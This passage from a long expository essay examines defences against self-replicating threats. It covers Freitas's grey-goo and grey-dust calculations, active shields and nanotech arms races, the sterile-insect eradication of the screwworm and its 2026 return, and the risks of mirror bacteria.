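where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the power that arrives as sunlight. At 100 MJ/kg, Freitas finds that conversion slow enough to warm the Earth by about 4°C takes about 20 months. He puts the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists near that level. Faster machines run hotter and show up sooner. If they heated the surface to 100°C, the last doubling would take about 12 days.

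Machines could also multiply quickly at first and slow down later. In one of Freitas's examples, machines with a τ of 100 seconds keep the surface below 27°C and can multiply freely until they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. After that, their total heat output has to stay constant, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings take about seven months.

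These times are probably too long. Freitas multiplied 100 MJ per kilogram of finished machine by the mass of the whole biosphere, but by his own carbon limit the last doubling produces only about a ninth of that mass. His total is also five times the heat he expects from burning all living things. With a ninth of the heat, the 20 months become a little over two, and the seven months become about four weeks. Some of his other simplifications make the times too short. For instance, a more realistic value of ε adds about 40%.

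Two months is still far longer than two hours, so the argument holds after the correction. It depends much more on the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory release only 0.1 MJ/kg. At that value, Freitas's formula allows a last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water. Nobody knows how to design such a machine, and living cells, after billions of years of evolution, still dissipate about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

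Replicators slow enough to stay cool would still have to outpace the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimates that this would require consuming between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter every year. At that rate, people would have years to notice the replicators by taking samples.

### Dust that feeds on air

Airborne machines are a much worse case. Freitas considers a "grey dust" made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which the machines take from the air while sunlight powers them. Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface, relative to their mass, for collecting light and carbon dioxide. But ultraviolet light destroys machines too small to carry a protective layer of graphite. The smallest durable design has a radius of 275 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a τ of about 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes.

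The dust keeps growing until the machines' combined cross-section equals the surface area of the Earth, which Freitas calls 100% opacity. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time it takes to spread around the world, the dust reaches 1% opacity after 1.85 days and 100% after 2.0 days. Existing instruments can detect a 1% change in sunlight, so defenders who rely on them have about 3.5 hours before opacity reaches 100%.

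Better detectors help surprisingly little, as the formula for the time left after detection makes clear.

| Share of the full population at detection | Machines per cubic metre of air | Time until full opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 3.5 hours |
| One millionth | 500 | 10.6 hours |
| One hundred-millionth | 5 | 14 hours |

Freitas thinks a refined version of the dust counters used in microchip factories might reach the last row. It would have to work in ordinary air, which in the quiet countryside contains about 20 million dust particles per cubic metre. The detector would have to find one machine among four million harmless particles, and success would gain the defenders ten and a half hours.

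Once the machines block all the sunlight, they shade each other and new ones add nothing to the total light collected, so growth becomes linear. The replicators would no longer outgrow the defence, and they would take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air. Defenders have 3.5 hours to prevent the darkness, but if they miss that deadline, they can still save the remaining carbon dioxide, which plants need to live.

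### A net around the Earth

Freitas proposes countering the dust with microscopic robots that cannot copy themselves. Each would unfold a patch of mesh about a tenth of a millimetre across, with holes 460 nanometres wide, small enough to trap the dust. Together the patches would cover the planet. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kg for each of a million launch sites, roughly one per town. The robots would rise above the dust and sink through it at 10 centimetres per second, clearing the atmosphere in about 24 hours.

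Even the most sensitive detector would give less than a day's warning, so the sky would go dark before the day-long sweep was over. Freitas gives the robots enough storage for 28 times the dust needed for full opacity, which is about as much as the replicators could produce in the meantime.

Leaks are a more serious difficulty. While the dust is sparse enough to grow exponentially, survivors multiply by more than 40 trillion in 24 hours, so a daily sweep that misses one machine in 40 trillion does no more than keep their number constant. Freitas estimates that at 1% opacity about a billionth of the machines would be inside insects, which is some 40,000 times more than the sweep can miss. He suggests quarantining or inspecting insects as they pass through the net, but there are at least 10¹⁸ insects.

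A faster net could miss many more machines and still work. Freitas mentions a version with 10,000 times as much mesh that filters the whole atmosphere in 15 minutes. The dust grows by only 39% in that time, so it would shrink overall even if the net missed 70% of the machines on every pass. The share the net can miss depends on how long a sweep takes compared with τ. The extra speed requires about 44 million tonnes of mesh, though, so this defence seems to rely more on brute force than on insight.

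Either way the net has to be ready beforehand. No factory that exists today could make 88,000 tonnes of robots in 3.5 hours, and launch crews would need them on site already. Preparation is the first of three advantages that Freitas gives the defenders over equally advanced attackers. The others are that defensive machines don't have to spend effort on copying themselves, and that breaking a complex machine takes less than building one. He states the requirement as a ratio: defenders can hold the attackers steady if

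defenders' mass ≥ (time to find and disable one attacker / τ) × attackers' mass

If defenders need 10 seconds per machine and the attackers have a τ of 1,000 seconds, the defenders therefore have to weigh only 1% as much as the attackers. This is the critical number c·τ in another form. The defence has the advantage as long as it can find the attackers quickly, which it can't do when they are rare and hidden.

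### Replicators that wait

Freitas thinks the best strategy for a malicious attack has two phases, which he calls Build and Destroy. First the machines spread and multiply while hiding as well as they can. Then they stop copying themselves and only destroy. At that point the defenders have only one of their three advantages left, preparation.

His example of an infested human body shows how much early detection matters. About five trillion machines, weighing 40 grams in total, could kill a person in one second. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of their number, so one milligram of them would take about 60 years.

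Kurzweil (2006) describes a similar attack on the whole biosphere. He worries less about ordinary grey goo, which would spread in a slow front that people would notice, than about the scattered seeds that *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* also describes. In his version, the seeds use only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms until a signal tells them to multiply, and they then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Growing from such a small share takes 50 doublings, so each doubling would have to take no more than about 108 seconds.

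Waste heat makes the 90 minutes doubtful. Machines that release 100 MJ/kg could not finish that fast without burning the biomass they feed on. Even if they released enough heat to boil everything, their last doubling would take a day or more with the correction above. But the machines could not be detected by their heat while they were waiting. By Freitas's figures, Kurzweil's seeds would contain about one kilogram of carbon in total, divided among perhaps a thousand machines per square metre of the Earth's surface.

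Finding hostile replicators would require a cell-by-cell search. Freitas calculates that 10²¹ monitoring robots could enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, spending 100 seconds in each. Together they would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, about 0.1% of the power humanity generated at the time of his calculation. This might be feasible for a civilisation with mature nanotechnology, but it would mean putting machines inside every plant, animal and fungus before there was any sign of an attack.

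Kurzweil puts the claim about superior intelligence more plainly than anyone else in this debate when he writes that "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge". But he agrees that nobody can start to design a defence once the signal has come, so in his own scenario that intelligence is useless unless people have applied it years earlier.

### Does grey goo have to be intelligent?

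If the defence must be more intelligent than the threat, it matters how intelligent the threat is. Arguably, grey goo could never wipe out humanity unless it could think.

A machine that copies itself from materials it finds needs a source of energy and a design to copy. It must also be able to move, find and refine materials, make and assemble parts, and make decisions. Those decisions can be as simple as "go straight", but people could easily collect a machine that only goes straight and reuse its parts. People would defend what they need to live, and by then they would have advanced machines of their own. To take everything from a society that is fighting back, the replicators would have to outsmart it. By this reasoning, grey goo without intelligence might be as destructive as a hurricane, but only intelligent goo could cause extinction. The real danger would then be hostile AI, and the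 measures that keep AI under control would also stop the goo.

The obvious reply is that stupid machines with a head start can become too numerous to destroy. A machine the size of an ant could copy itself in an hour from wood, plastic or flesh, have a poisonous bite, hide in dark corners and send a few of its offspring elsewhere. After 33 hours there would be more of them than people, though none would have made a decision more complicated than looking for a dark place. Drexler noted that we have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies, and neither can plan. But no pest has come close to exterminating humanity, so pests are evidence that mindless replicators are hard to control, not that they can win outright.

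A replicator that needs only a few common molecules is a better counterexample, because it doesn't have to take anything that people are guarding. An airborne mould living on carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen could use up the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Plants would starve, the planet would freeze, and people in sealed shelters would survive only until their supplies ran out. The mould would need neither tools for analysing minerals nor a strategy. Freitas's grey dust is a mechanical version, and his figure of 72 days suggests how fast an artificial one might work. The fern *Azolla* is a natural precedent. It may have removed a large share of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide about 49 million years ago, though over hundreds of thousands of years.

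Computer viruses show where the argument goes wrong. A virus may break into thousands of machines by entering the same line of text into every form it finds, because its author worked out why that line works before releasing it. A hostile replicator can likewise use methods its designer worked out in advance, so it has to get past only the defences that exist on the day of its release. Whether it could also defeat defences invented later depends on how much later they are invented, but with a τ of minutes or hours that may not matter.

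The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that mindless machines are unlikely to beat a prepared and intelligent defence by accident. Freitas thinks grey goo would take a long, deliberate effort to create and is very unlikely to arise by accident. Defenders would also have an advantage over machines with a fixed design, as they would over rigid hunter probes, because such machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Defenders would lose that advantage against an intelligent replicator. Kurzweil expects clever technology to protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but concedes that they could do little against a hostile system more intelligent than they are.

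### When the shield is the danger

A shield that copies itself, spreads through the biosphere and waits for a signal looks exactly like the first stage of Kurzweil's attack. He raises this problem but says only that people must make sure the shield is friendly. According to *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, the computer scientist Bill Joy and others objected that such a shield would itself be a danger.

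Marlow, a novelist, calls Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal". He understands them as weapons of mass destruction controlled by a non-human intelligence that would have to be infallible. His alternative, which he wrote as an appendix to a thriller, is a "superswarm" of simpler machines already in place throughout the air and oceans and deep underground. Each one constantly broadcasts that all is well. If the signals in an area fade, the neighbouring machines attack from every side. An enemy therefore cannot win by destroying machines before they raise the alarm, and jamming the signal triggers the same response.

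The superswarm has no headquarters, so that healthy parts can destroy parts that malfunction. This works against local faults but not against a flaw in the design, which every machine would share. Marlow admits that nothing could stop the superswarm if it went wrong on a large scale. He also admits that his plan is "clearly insane", though he thinks doing without it is probably more insane.

Defenders could avoid part of the danger by using machines that cannot copy themselves, like those in Freitas's net, because a malfunction would then do limited damage. But *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that an immune system without self-replication would eventually fail against more sophisticated goo. The disagreement is mainly about whether defenders can stockpile enough machines in advance. Going by Freitas's figure of 88,000 tonnes, they probably could for a threat they had foreseen,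 but an unforeseen one would require self-replicating factories, which could themselves malfunction and multiply out of control.

The Foresight Institute's later version is meant to solve the design-flaw problem with variety. Several parties would each run part of the shield, and every part would watch the others as well as the outside world. If one turned on its neighbours, the rest would have enough combined strength to stop it. The surveillance data would stay encrypted unless they matched criteria everybody had agreed on. Even so, the institute admits to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover".

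### Arms races between states

Shields may also cause the war they are meant to prevent. Drexler saw that rivals fear any defence that can double as a weapon, so he proposed building shields that nobody could aim. One example was a system in space that would fire only at mass launches of missiles, could not identify whose missiles they were, and would operate without daily orders from any general. It would protect both sides without threatening either.

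Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) explains why rivals might not believe in such a shield. His main worry is that factories able to copy themselves would destabilise the balance between roughly equal states. He is less worried about grey goo. He thinks a freely multiplying germ that killed selected people would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against and useless against an enemy whose machines fight without people.

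Such factories might double in as little as 15 minutes and exhaust the available materials within a day. Each generation of delay would about double a rival's advantage in weapons, so a state that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to one. Under Lanchester's square law, its weapons would have to be 256 times as good to compensate. The gap would close when both sides ran out of materials, but Gubrud thinks even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. Each side would therefore feel pressure to start building first, and then to attack before the other caught up.

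A defensive build-up creates the same pressure. Gubrud expects deep shelters for a whole population to alarm a nuclear rival by making nuclear war look survivable. Slipping tiny machines into another country would be even more provocative, since they could be there to spy or to disable its weapons. To work, a shield against hidden replicators has to be everywhere, including inside other countries, so it looks like an invasion unless every government takes part. Gubrud also thinks that AI able to run factories and armies could create much the same instability without molecular machines, although conventional factories would multiply more slowly.

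Gubrud argues that cleverness would not save anyone once fighting began, because clever tactics and gadgets "are irrelevant if your enemy can simply blow you up". He proposes arms control, with inspections and open monitoring that governments agree on while they are still at peace, and eventually a common global security system. He thinks a ban on huge arsenals would be easier to verify than sceptics suppose, because the weapons and the factories that make them would be hard to miss.

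A shield is also a huge stock of machines, so inspectors would have to tell a permitted defence from a forbidden arsenal. That requires the kind of harmless-by-design system that Drexler described. The Foresight Institute would like all the powers to deploy the shield together, but it recognises that each has a reason to go first and has "no simple answer". Getting the defenders to act together, the sixth assumption, may therefore be harder than any of the engineering, and without agreement between governments, better design could make war more likely.

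### How likely the machines are

Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from living matter. The Foresight Institute, which has promoted nanotechnology for decades, says this level of the technology is probably still many years away.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that Drexler no longer thought large-scale molecular manufacturing needed self-replicating machines, and that he believed it could be inherently safe. He still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to an "overactive fear". In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the grey goo scenario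 "an obsolete distraction", although he still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns.

Drexler's later work concerns what he calls atomically precise manufacturing, in which arrays of tiny devices guide reactive molecules into place. Notes of a conversation with him, published by Open Philanthropy (2015), stress the difference between the capabilities he discussed in *Engines of Creation* and those in his later technical book, *Nanosystems*. Such an array is more like a factory than a bacterium, because it cannot move away and feed on leaves.

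According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, Kurzweil suspected that the move away from replicators was largely political, and he thought people would still need them to defend against malevolent ones. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* adds that replicators would probably have military uses and that a determined terrorist could defeat the safeguards. These points don't make replicators any easier to build, but they limit what we can conclude from Drexler's change of mind. If industry has no use for free-living replicators, an accident becomes much less likely, and the remaining danger is that someone builds them deliberately.

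Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves in the open, though simulations could continue. He also called for constant infrared surveillance of the Earth from satellites to find unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. The satellites would detect hot, fast replicators but not Kurzweil's kilogram of slow-spreading ones. Stopping those would require either a successful moratorium or census robots already in place.

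## The screwworm and the sterile-insect method

People drove the New World screwworm out of North and Central America with the help of one clever idea, although Drexler named another fly, the fruit fly, among the replicators that people already struggle to control. The screwworm is about the size of a housefly. The female lays her eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including humans, and the larvae eat living flesh. Even a tick bite or the navel of a newborn calf is enough of a wound. A severe infestation can kill an animal within one to two weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026).

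A screwworm generation takes about three weeks in warm weather, so the flies multiply far more slowly than the machines Freitas imagined. They had also filled their range long before anyone tried to eradicate them, and cold winters and the supply of wounds limited their numbers. The defenders therefore did not face exponential growth and had time for an idea that took 17 years to prove.

### Knipling's idea

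In 1937 Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), thought of controlling the screwworm by breeding the flies in huge numbers, sterilising them and releasing them among the wild ones. A female screwworm normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. Males mate repeatedly, so killing half of them would achieve little, because the other half could fertilise all the females. Releasing a sterile male reduces the population more than killing a fertile one, because he prevents the wild females he mates with from reproducing.

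Knipling's superiors did not take the idea seriously, according to *A Personal Account of Developing the Sterile Insect Technique* (Baumhover, 2002), a memoir by the entomologist who ran the field trials. No one knew how to sterilise a fly without crippling it, either. Knipling's colleague Bushland had developed a way to rear larvae on minced beef and blood instead of live rabbits or calves, but every chemical he tried as a sterilant failed. The solution came by luck, from a popular article against atomic bomb tests that the geneticist H. J. Muller wrote in 1950. Muller explained that X-rays cause lethal mutations in the sperm of fruit flies. Another colleague showed Knipling the article, and Bushland then found that irradiated screwworm males could still compete for mates in cages.

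### Why the method works better on a small population

Knipling (1955), in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*, described the principles and limits of the method. Long (2019), in *Sterile Insect Technique for the Elimination of Screwworm Flies*, writes his model as an equation. Let F be the number of wild females, with an equal number of wild males, and S the number of sterile males present in each generation. Let g be the factor by which the wild population would multiply per generation if nobody interfered. If females mate at random, a share F/(S + F) of them mate with fertile males, and the next generation has

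F′ = g · F · F/(S + F)

females. Suppose there are one million wild females, two million sterile males in every generation, and g = 1, so that the wild population would otherwise stay constant.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 333,333 | 6 |
| 2 | 47,619 | 42 |
| 3 | 1,107 | 1,806 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | |

The number of sterile males stays the same, but they compete with fewer wild males each generation. The wild population falls by two thirds in the first generation, and in the third it falls by about 98% from the second.

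Killing flies directly becomes less efficient as they become rarer. If a round of insecticide costs a fixed amount and kills 90% of the flies, each round kills a tenth as many as the one before, so the cost per dead fly rises tenfold with each round. The earlier calculation for guns avoided this problem by assuming that every gun always has a target. In practice, somebody has to find the survivors, and a crew looking for infested wounds has to inspect as many cattle when flies are rare as when they are common. With the sterile-insect method, nobody has to find the last females, because mating brings them to the sterile males.

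If g is greater than 1, the equation gives a simple condition. The wild population shrinks only if

S/F > g − 1

In a textbook exercise that Long analyses, a population of 10,000 females grows by 10% per generation, so g is 1.1 and the defenders need more than 1,000 sterile males. With 900 the population keeps growing, and with 1,500 it dies out.

*Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* gives the example of a population that multiplies fivefold each generation. Such a population shrinks only if sterile males outnumber wild males by more than 4 to 1. If the ratio starts at 9 to 1, a million insects fall to 500,000 in the first generation, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and zero. An insecticide that killed 90% of each generation would also leave 500,000 after the first, but it would only halve the population each time, so 31,250 insects would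 remain after five generations.

The condition also implies that a factory with a fixed output can defeat at most S/(g − 1) wild females, just as a fixed stock of guns can defeat at most c·τ machines. Above that number, the wild population grows and the ratio of sterile to wild males falls, so the same number of sterile males becomes less effective each generation.

Screwworm populations grow less than fivefold per generation. *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias, 2019) reports that a population can double in 14 days in good conditions, but takes 54 to 139 days in the tropics. With three-week generations, the growth factor g is about 2.8 at best and 1.1 to 1.3 in the tropics, so a ratio of 1.8 sterile males to each wild male ought to be enough everywhere. FAO, the United Nations' agriculture organisation, asks for at least 10.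 A large margin makes sense because factory-reared males compete less well than wild ones and often land in the wrong place. If only a fifth of them are effective, the required ratio rises from 1.8 to 9.

### From Curaçao to Panama

The first releases of sterile males alone took place on Sanibel Island, off Florida, in the winter of 1952–53. Within eight weeks every egg mass the researchers found was sterile, but in the twelfth week they found a fertile one. Wild flies kept arriving from the mainland, only two miles away.

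Curaçao was a better test, because it lies about 65 km from Venezuela. In spring 1954 Baumhover's team released about 80 irradiated flies per square kilometre each week. Only 15% of egg masses were sterile, and the number of egg masses found each week more than doubled. In the model, a sterile share of 15% stops a population only if g is below 1.18. The team then released four times as many flies on one half of the island as on the other. Sterility was 53% on the half that received more flies and 28% on the other half. In August the team used the higher rate across the whole island, while the wild population was in its seasonal decline. Sterility reached 100% in the seventh week, and the last eggs appeared in the fourteenth. The campaign needed fewer than 200,000 flies a week.

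The Florida programme was much larger, with a planned output of 50 million flies a week. After a promising test in 1957, the USDA wanted more research, and Knipling told the state's governor that two more years of research would save the programme $2 million a year. The governor asked why they should wait when ranchers were losing $10 million a year. The coldest winter on record in the Southeast then killed the screwworms north of a line from Tampa to Vero Beach, and the USDA rapidly expanded production to stop them from returning. The Southeast was free of screwworms about a year later.

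Operations in Texas began in 1962. The USDA declared the rest of the United States free of screwworms in 1966 and Texas in 1982. A joint commission with Mexico, founded in 1972, extended eradication southwards, and the campaign reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that eradication cost more than $750 million.

The campaign stopped at the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia, where the land is narrow. South America still had screwworms, so sterile flies had to be released at the gap indefinitely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the USDA spent about $20 million a year on this barrier from 2012, which included producing 20 million flies a week.

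### The 1972 outbreak and adaptation without thought

The campaign nearly failed in Texas. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* gives 473 confirmed cases in the United States for 1971. In 1972 there were about 95,600, although the programme had been releasing about 135 million sterile flies a week as the wild population grew. Some scientists suspected that the wild flies had changed, and others suspected that the factory flies had deteriorated.

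Either change could have come about by natural selection, without any fly working anything out. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose that in the population that multiplies fivefold, with nine million sterile males, 100 of the million females happen to avoid factory males, perhaps because of their smell. In the first generation, an ordinary female leaves half a daughter on average, while a female that avoids factory males leaves five. If every daughter inherits the habit, then after four generations the ordinary females have fallen from a million to about 120, but there are 62,500 that avoid factory males. The larger the share of ordinary females that mate with sterile males, the greater the advantage of avoiding those males.

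Selection also happens inside the factory. Flies that breed well in a crowded cage leave the most descendants there, whether or not they could find a mate in the Texas scrub. With about 17 generations a year, the colony may gradually fill with flies that thrive in the factory but rarely mate with wild flies once released. The defenders would be causing this themselves by measuring success by the number of flies produced.

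The evidence for either explanation is thin. Gutierrez and colleagues cite genetic work that found similar gene variants in widely separated wild populations and no barrier to mating between them. They also quote a researcher who saw no good evidence that laboratory strains compete badly in the field. In their own analysis, cold at McAllen, Texas, and rainfall in north-western Mexico in one year together accounted for 63% of the variation in the next year's cases, on a logarithmic scale, while the number of sterile flies released was not a significant predictor. The year before the 1972 outbreak was unusually mild and wet. Gutierrez and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the releases had only 1.7% of the effect they would have had with perfectly competitive and well-placed flies, and they suspect that poor placement mattered more than weak males.

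The cold years of 1976 to 1980 probably reduced the wild screwworm population until the sterile flies vastly outnumbered it, and the sterile flies then eliminated the rest. One critic, Readshaw, went too far in concluding that the cold had suppressed the fly and that its eradication was a "grand delusion". Gutierrez and colleagues' weather formula predicts large outbreaks in 1991, 2007, 2009 and 2010, but none occurred because no screwworms were left. Cold also cannot explain eradication in tropical Mexico and Central America.

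Females could still, in principle, evolve to reject factory males. Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022) modelled this kind of resistance and found the method robust, provided that programmes avoid some basic pitfalls. A female can avoid factory males only if she can tell them from wild ones, so refreshing the colony with wild flies probably helps.

### The return northwards

In 2022 the barrier zone in Panama had 621 cases, the most since the country declared eradication in 2006. Screwworms spread beyond the zone in January 2023, reached southern Mexico by November 2024 and arrived in Texas in June 2026. By August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, health authorities had reported about 185,000 animal cases and more than 2,000 human cases in Mexico and Central America.

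No government has explained publicly why the barrier failed. The USDA pointed to poor wound care and to scarce, lower-quality supplies for the factory. It also noted that cattle numbers in Darién had doubled, from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022. More cattle means more wounds, so the wild fly population could have outgrown a supply of sterile flies that had been adequate for years. Some researchers suspect that the old factory strain had weakened, a suspicion also raised in 1972. People also carried the fly north. In KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026), US agriculture secretary Brooke Rollins said that screwworms typically travel long distances because humans move animals. In a day, a lorry can carry infested cattle across a barrier that would stop flying insects.

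For a while the American response seemed to be working. The USDA counted 30 cases in June, 14 in July, four in August and three in September, and Rollins credited the combined effort of governments and ranchers. Then the count rose to 36 in October and 104 in November. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) gives a total of 191 in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November. An entomologist quoted in Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) said that the summer had been too hot and dry for the flies. The increase from October to November corresponds to a doubling about every 20 days, close to the species' maximum growth rate, though better reporting and new arrivals from Mexico may account for some of it.

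The outbreak is much worse further south. Mexico's cumulative total rose from 16,628 cases in March to 30,522 in June (Ávila, *Gusano barrenador avanza al norte*, 2026). By 21 November, the country had recorded 899 human cases and ten deaths since April 2025, with cases in 30 of its 32 states (Excélsior, *Suman 899 casos de miasis en humanos por gusano barrenador en México*). Honduras has had more than 8,500 cases, and its inspectors have examined nearly a million animals, concentrating on cattle in transit (Infobae, *Honduras inspecciona casi un millón de animales ante más de 8,500 casos*, 2026).

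The supply of sterile flies is now the main bottleneck. Plants in Panama and southern Mexico together produce about 200 million a week. The 1957 Florida test and later releases in Mexico used 386 flies per square kilometre each week. At that rate, the current supply covers about 520,000 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of Mexico, with none left for Texas or Central America. When the USDA moved releases towards Arizona and New Mexico in the autumn, more cases appeared in South Texas. A plant with a planned capacity of 300 million a week should open in Texas in April 2027, but a regional director of the state's animal health agency does not expect enough flies until late 2027.

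This response has been slow. The Mexican plant opened in June 2026, about 41 months after the barrier failed. At the growth rates Gutierrez and colleagues report for the tropics, an unchecked population would double between 9 and 23 times in that period. Some of the delay was political. In 2025 Rollins accused Mexico of restricting the aircraft that released the flies and charging duty on fly shipments. Mexico's agriculture minister replied that the American contractor had only just completed the paperwork required by Mexican law. The two governments also have to weigh the risk of spreading the fly against the cattle trade. USDA APHIS (2026), the department's animal health service, lists four border ports reopening to Mexican cattle, one a month from late August to the end of November. American cases were few at the time of the first two reopening dates but surged in the months of the last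 two.

### Insight, factories and governments

Florida had already tried to control screwworms by force, with an expensive programme of treating wounds that reduced cases in the state from 1.3 million in 1934 to fewer than 49,000 in 1936. Yet in 1957 screwworms were still infesting 80 to 100% of newborn calves in the area of the sterile-fly test. Treating wounds suppressed the fly only for as long as people kept doing it, whereas Knipling's method eliminated it. Killing wild flies also makes Knipling's method more effective, because it raises the ratio of sterile to wild flies. When screwworms returned to Curaçao in the 1970s, workers used poisoned bait to reduce them by 65 to 85% before sterile males eliminated the rest.

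Knipling's insight was essential, but the defenders still needed twice as many sterile flies when the wild population doubled, just as they would need twice as many shells. His idea made each released fly more damaging and the last wild flies easy to reach. It still required an industry that could produce flies by the hundred million, inspectors to show where to release them, and neighbouring states willing to let the aircraft in.

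Klassen and Curtis (2005) describe how three researchers, including Knipling, independently thought of controlling pests by releasing insects that introduce sterility. A. S. Serebrovskii worked in Moscow, but could not succeed in the conditions of the Second World War. F. L. Vanderplank worked on tsetse flies at a rural field station in what is now Tanzania. Knipling had the support of a large government department and, eventually, of ranchers who lobbied for the money.

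The method also depends on sexual reproduction, a weakness that many replicators lack. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* lists the requirements, including mass rearing, males that still mate normally after sterilisation, females that normally mate once, and a low wild population. Bacteria that divide in two and machines that build their own copies do not mate, so releasing sterile males would not stop them from reproducing.

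Even against the screwworm, people have left some of what they know unused. Current factories release both sexes because they cannot separate them at scale, although the sterile females contribute nothing. In 2016, *A transgenic male-only strain of the New World screwworm* described a genetically modified strain that could reduce the number of insects needed at least fourfold. The USDA still releases only conventional irradiated flies, and male-only strains need further regulatory review. After the Panama plant opened in 2006, the older plant in Mexico closed, leaving one factory to supply the barrier. Between late 2023 and May 2026, the USDA committed about $1 billion in emergency money to the outbreak, enough to fund the barrier for 50 years.

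## Mirror bacteria and the case for prevention

Prevention was the cheaper option for the screwworm, but the scientists who have studied the danger of mirror bacteria most closely think it may be the only option that works against them. A mirror bacterium would be a microbe in which every asymmetrical molecule is the mirror image of the one that ordinary life uses. None exists, and none could evolve from existing bacteria, because evolution changes a cell a little at a time and cannot reverse all its molecules at once, so somebody would have to make the first one in a laboratory.

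### Why a mirror bacterium might have few natural enemies

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. The two forms have the same atoms and bonds, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Life almost always uses only one form, so proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A cell with all its molecules reversed should work as well as the original, provided its food was also reversed or consisted of simple molecules with no handedness.

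A mirror bacterium's reversed molecules could disable much of an animal's immune system, according to Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune cells normally cut an invader's proteins into fragments and display them to other cells, which helps to start the production of antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Plants detect pathogens with receptors that recognise particular molecules. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* explains that mirror versions of those molecules would not fit the receptors.

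Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and in a healthy animal the immune system clears them. If it cleared mirror bacteria too slowly, they could multiply in the tissues until they harmed or killed the host. They would not need the specialised tools that ordinary pathogens use to attack one kind of host. Adamala and colleagues therefore fear that mirror bacteria could infect an unusually wide range of species.

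Outside a host, mirror bacteria would also escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Natural bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not infect mirror cells. Many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics that microbes release against competitors might not affect them.

### The warning of December 2024

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a 2019 workshop at which biologists saw mirror cells as possible factories for new medicines and as a way to learn how cells work. They recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund early research. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the foundation awarded two grants that year, totalling nearly $4 million.

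The warning in the journal *Science* came partly from people who had shared these hopes. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries and included specialists in immunology, plant disease, ecology and evolution (JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*). Two were Nobel laureates and 16 were members of scientific academies (McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Most of the group initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. That makes their conclusion more persuasive than if they had set out to prove it, though it still rests on inference from ordinary bacteria and individual mirror molecules.

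They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Even one that infected fewer hosts and spread to fewer places could do irreversible harm. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be exceptionally dangerous. The 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* sets out the analysis behind the article.

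Adamala and colleagues examined containment as one defence. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance absent from nature, like the artificial "vitamin" that Freitas and Merkle recommend for machines, but mutations could remove that dependence. Suppose one cell in a billion loses it. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so about a thousand of them would no longer need the substance. A second, independent dependence would cut the expected number to one in a million litres. Adamala and colleagues agree that several dependences would make escape less likely, but people could also remove them on purpose. Sealed laboratories do not solve the problem either, because accidents happen even in the most secure ones.

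### Finding a remedy and delivering it

Drugs are the most hopeful part of the defence. A few existing antibiotics have no handedness, or are mixtures of both forms, so they should work on mirror bacteria without modification. Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system*, names ciprofloxacin as a candidate. Most other antibiotics would probably fail. Wang describes a study in which researchers made mirror images of several antibiotics and found them largely inactive against ordinary bacteria. By symmetry, the usual versions of these drugs should be just as inactive against mirror bacteria.

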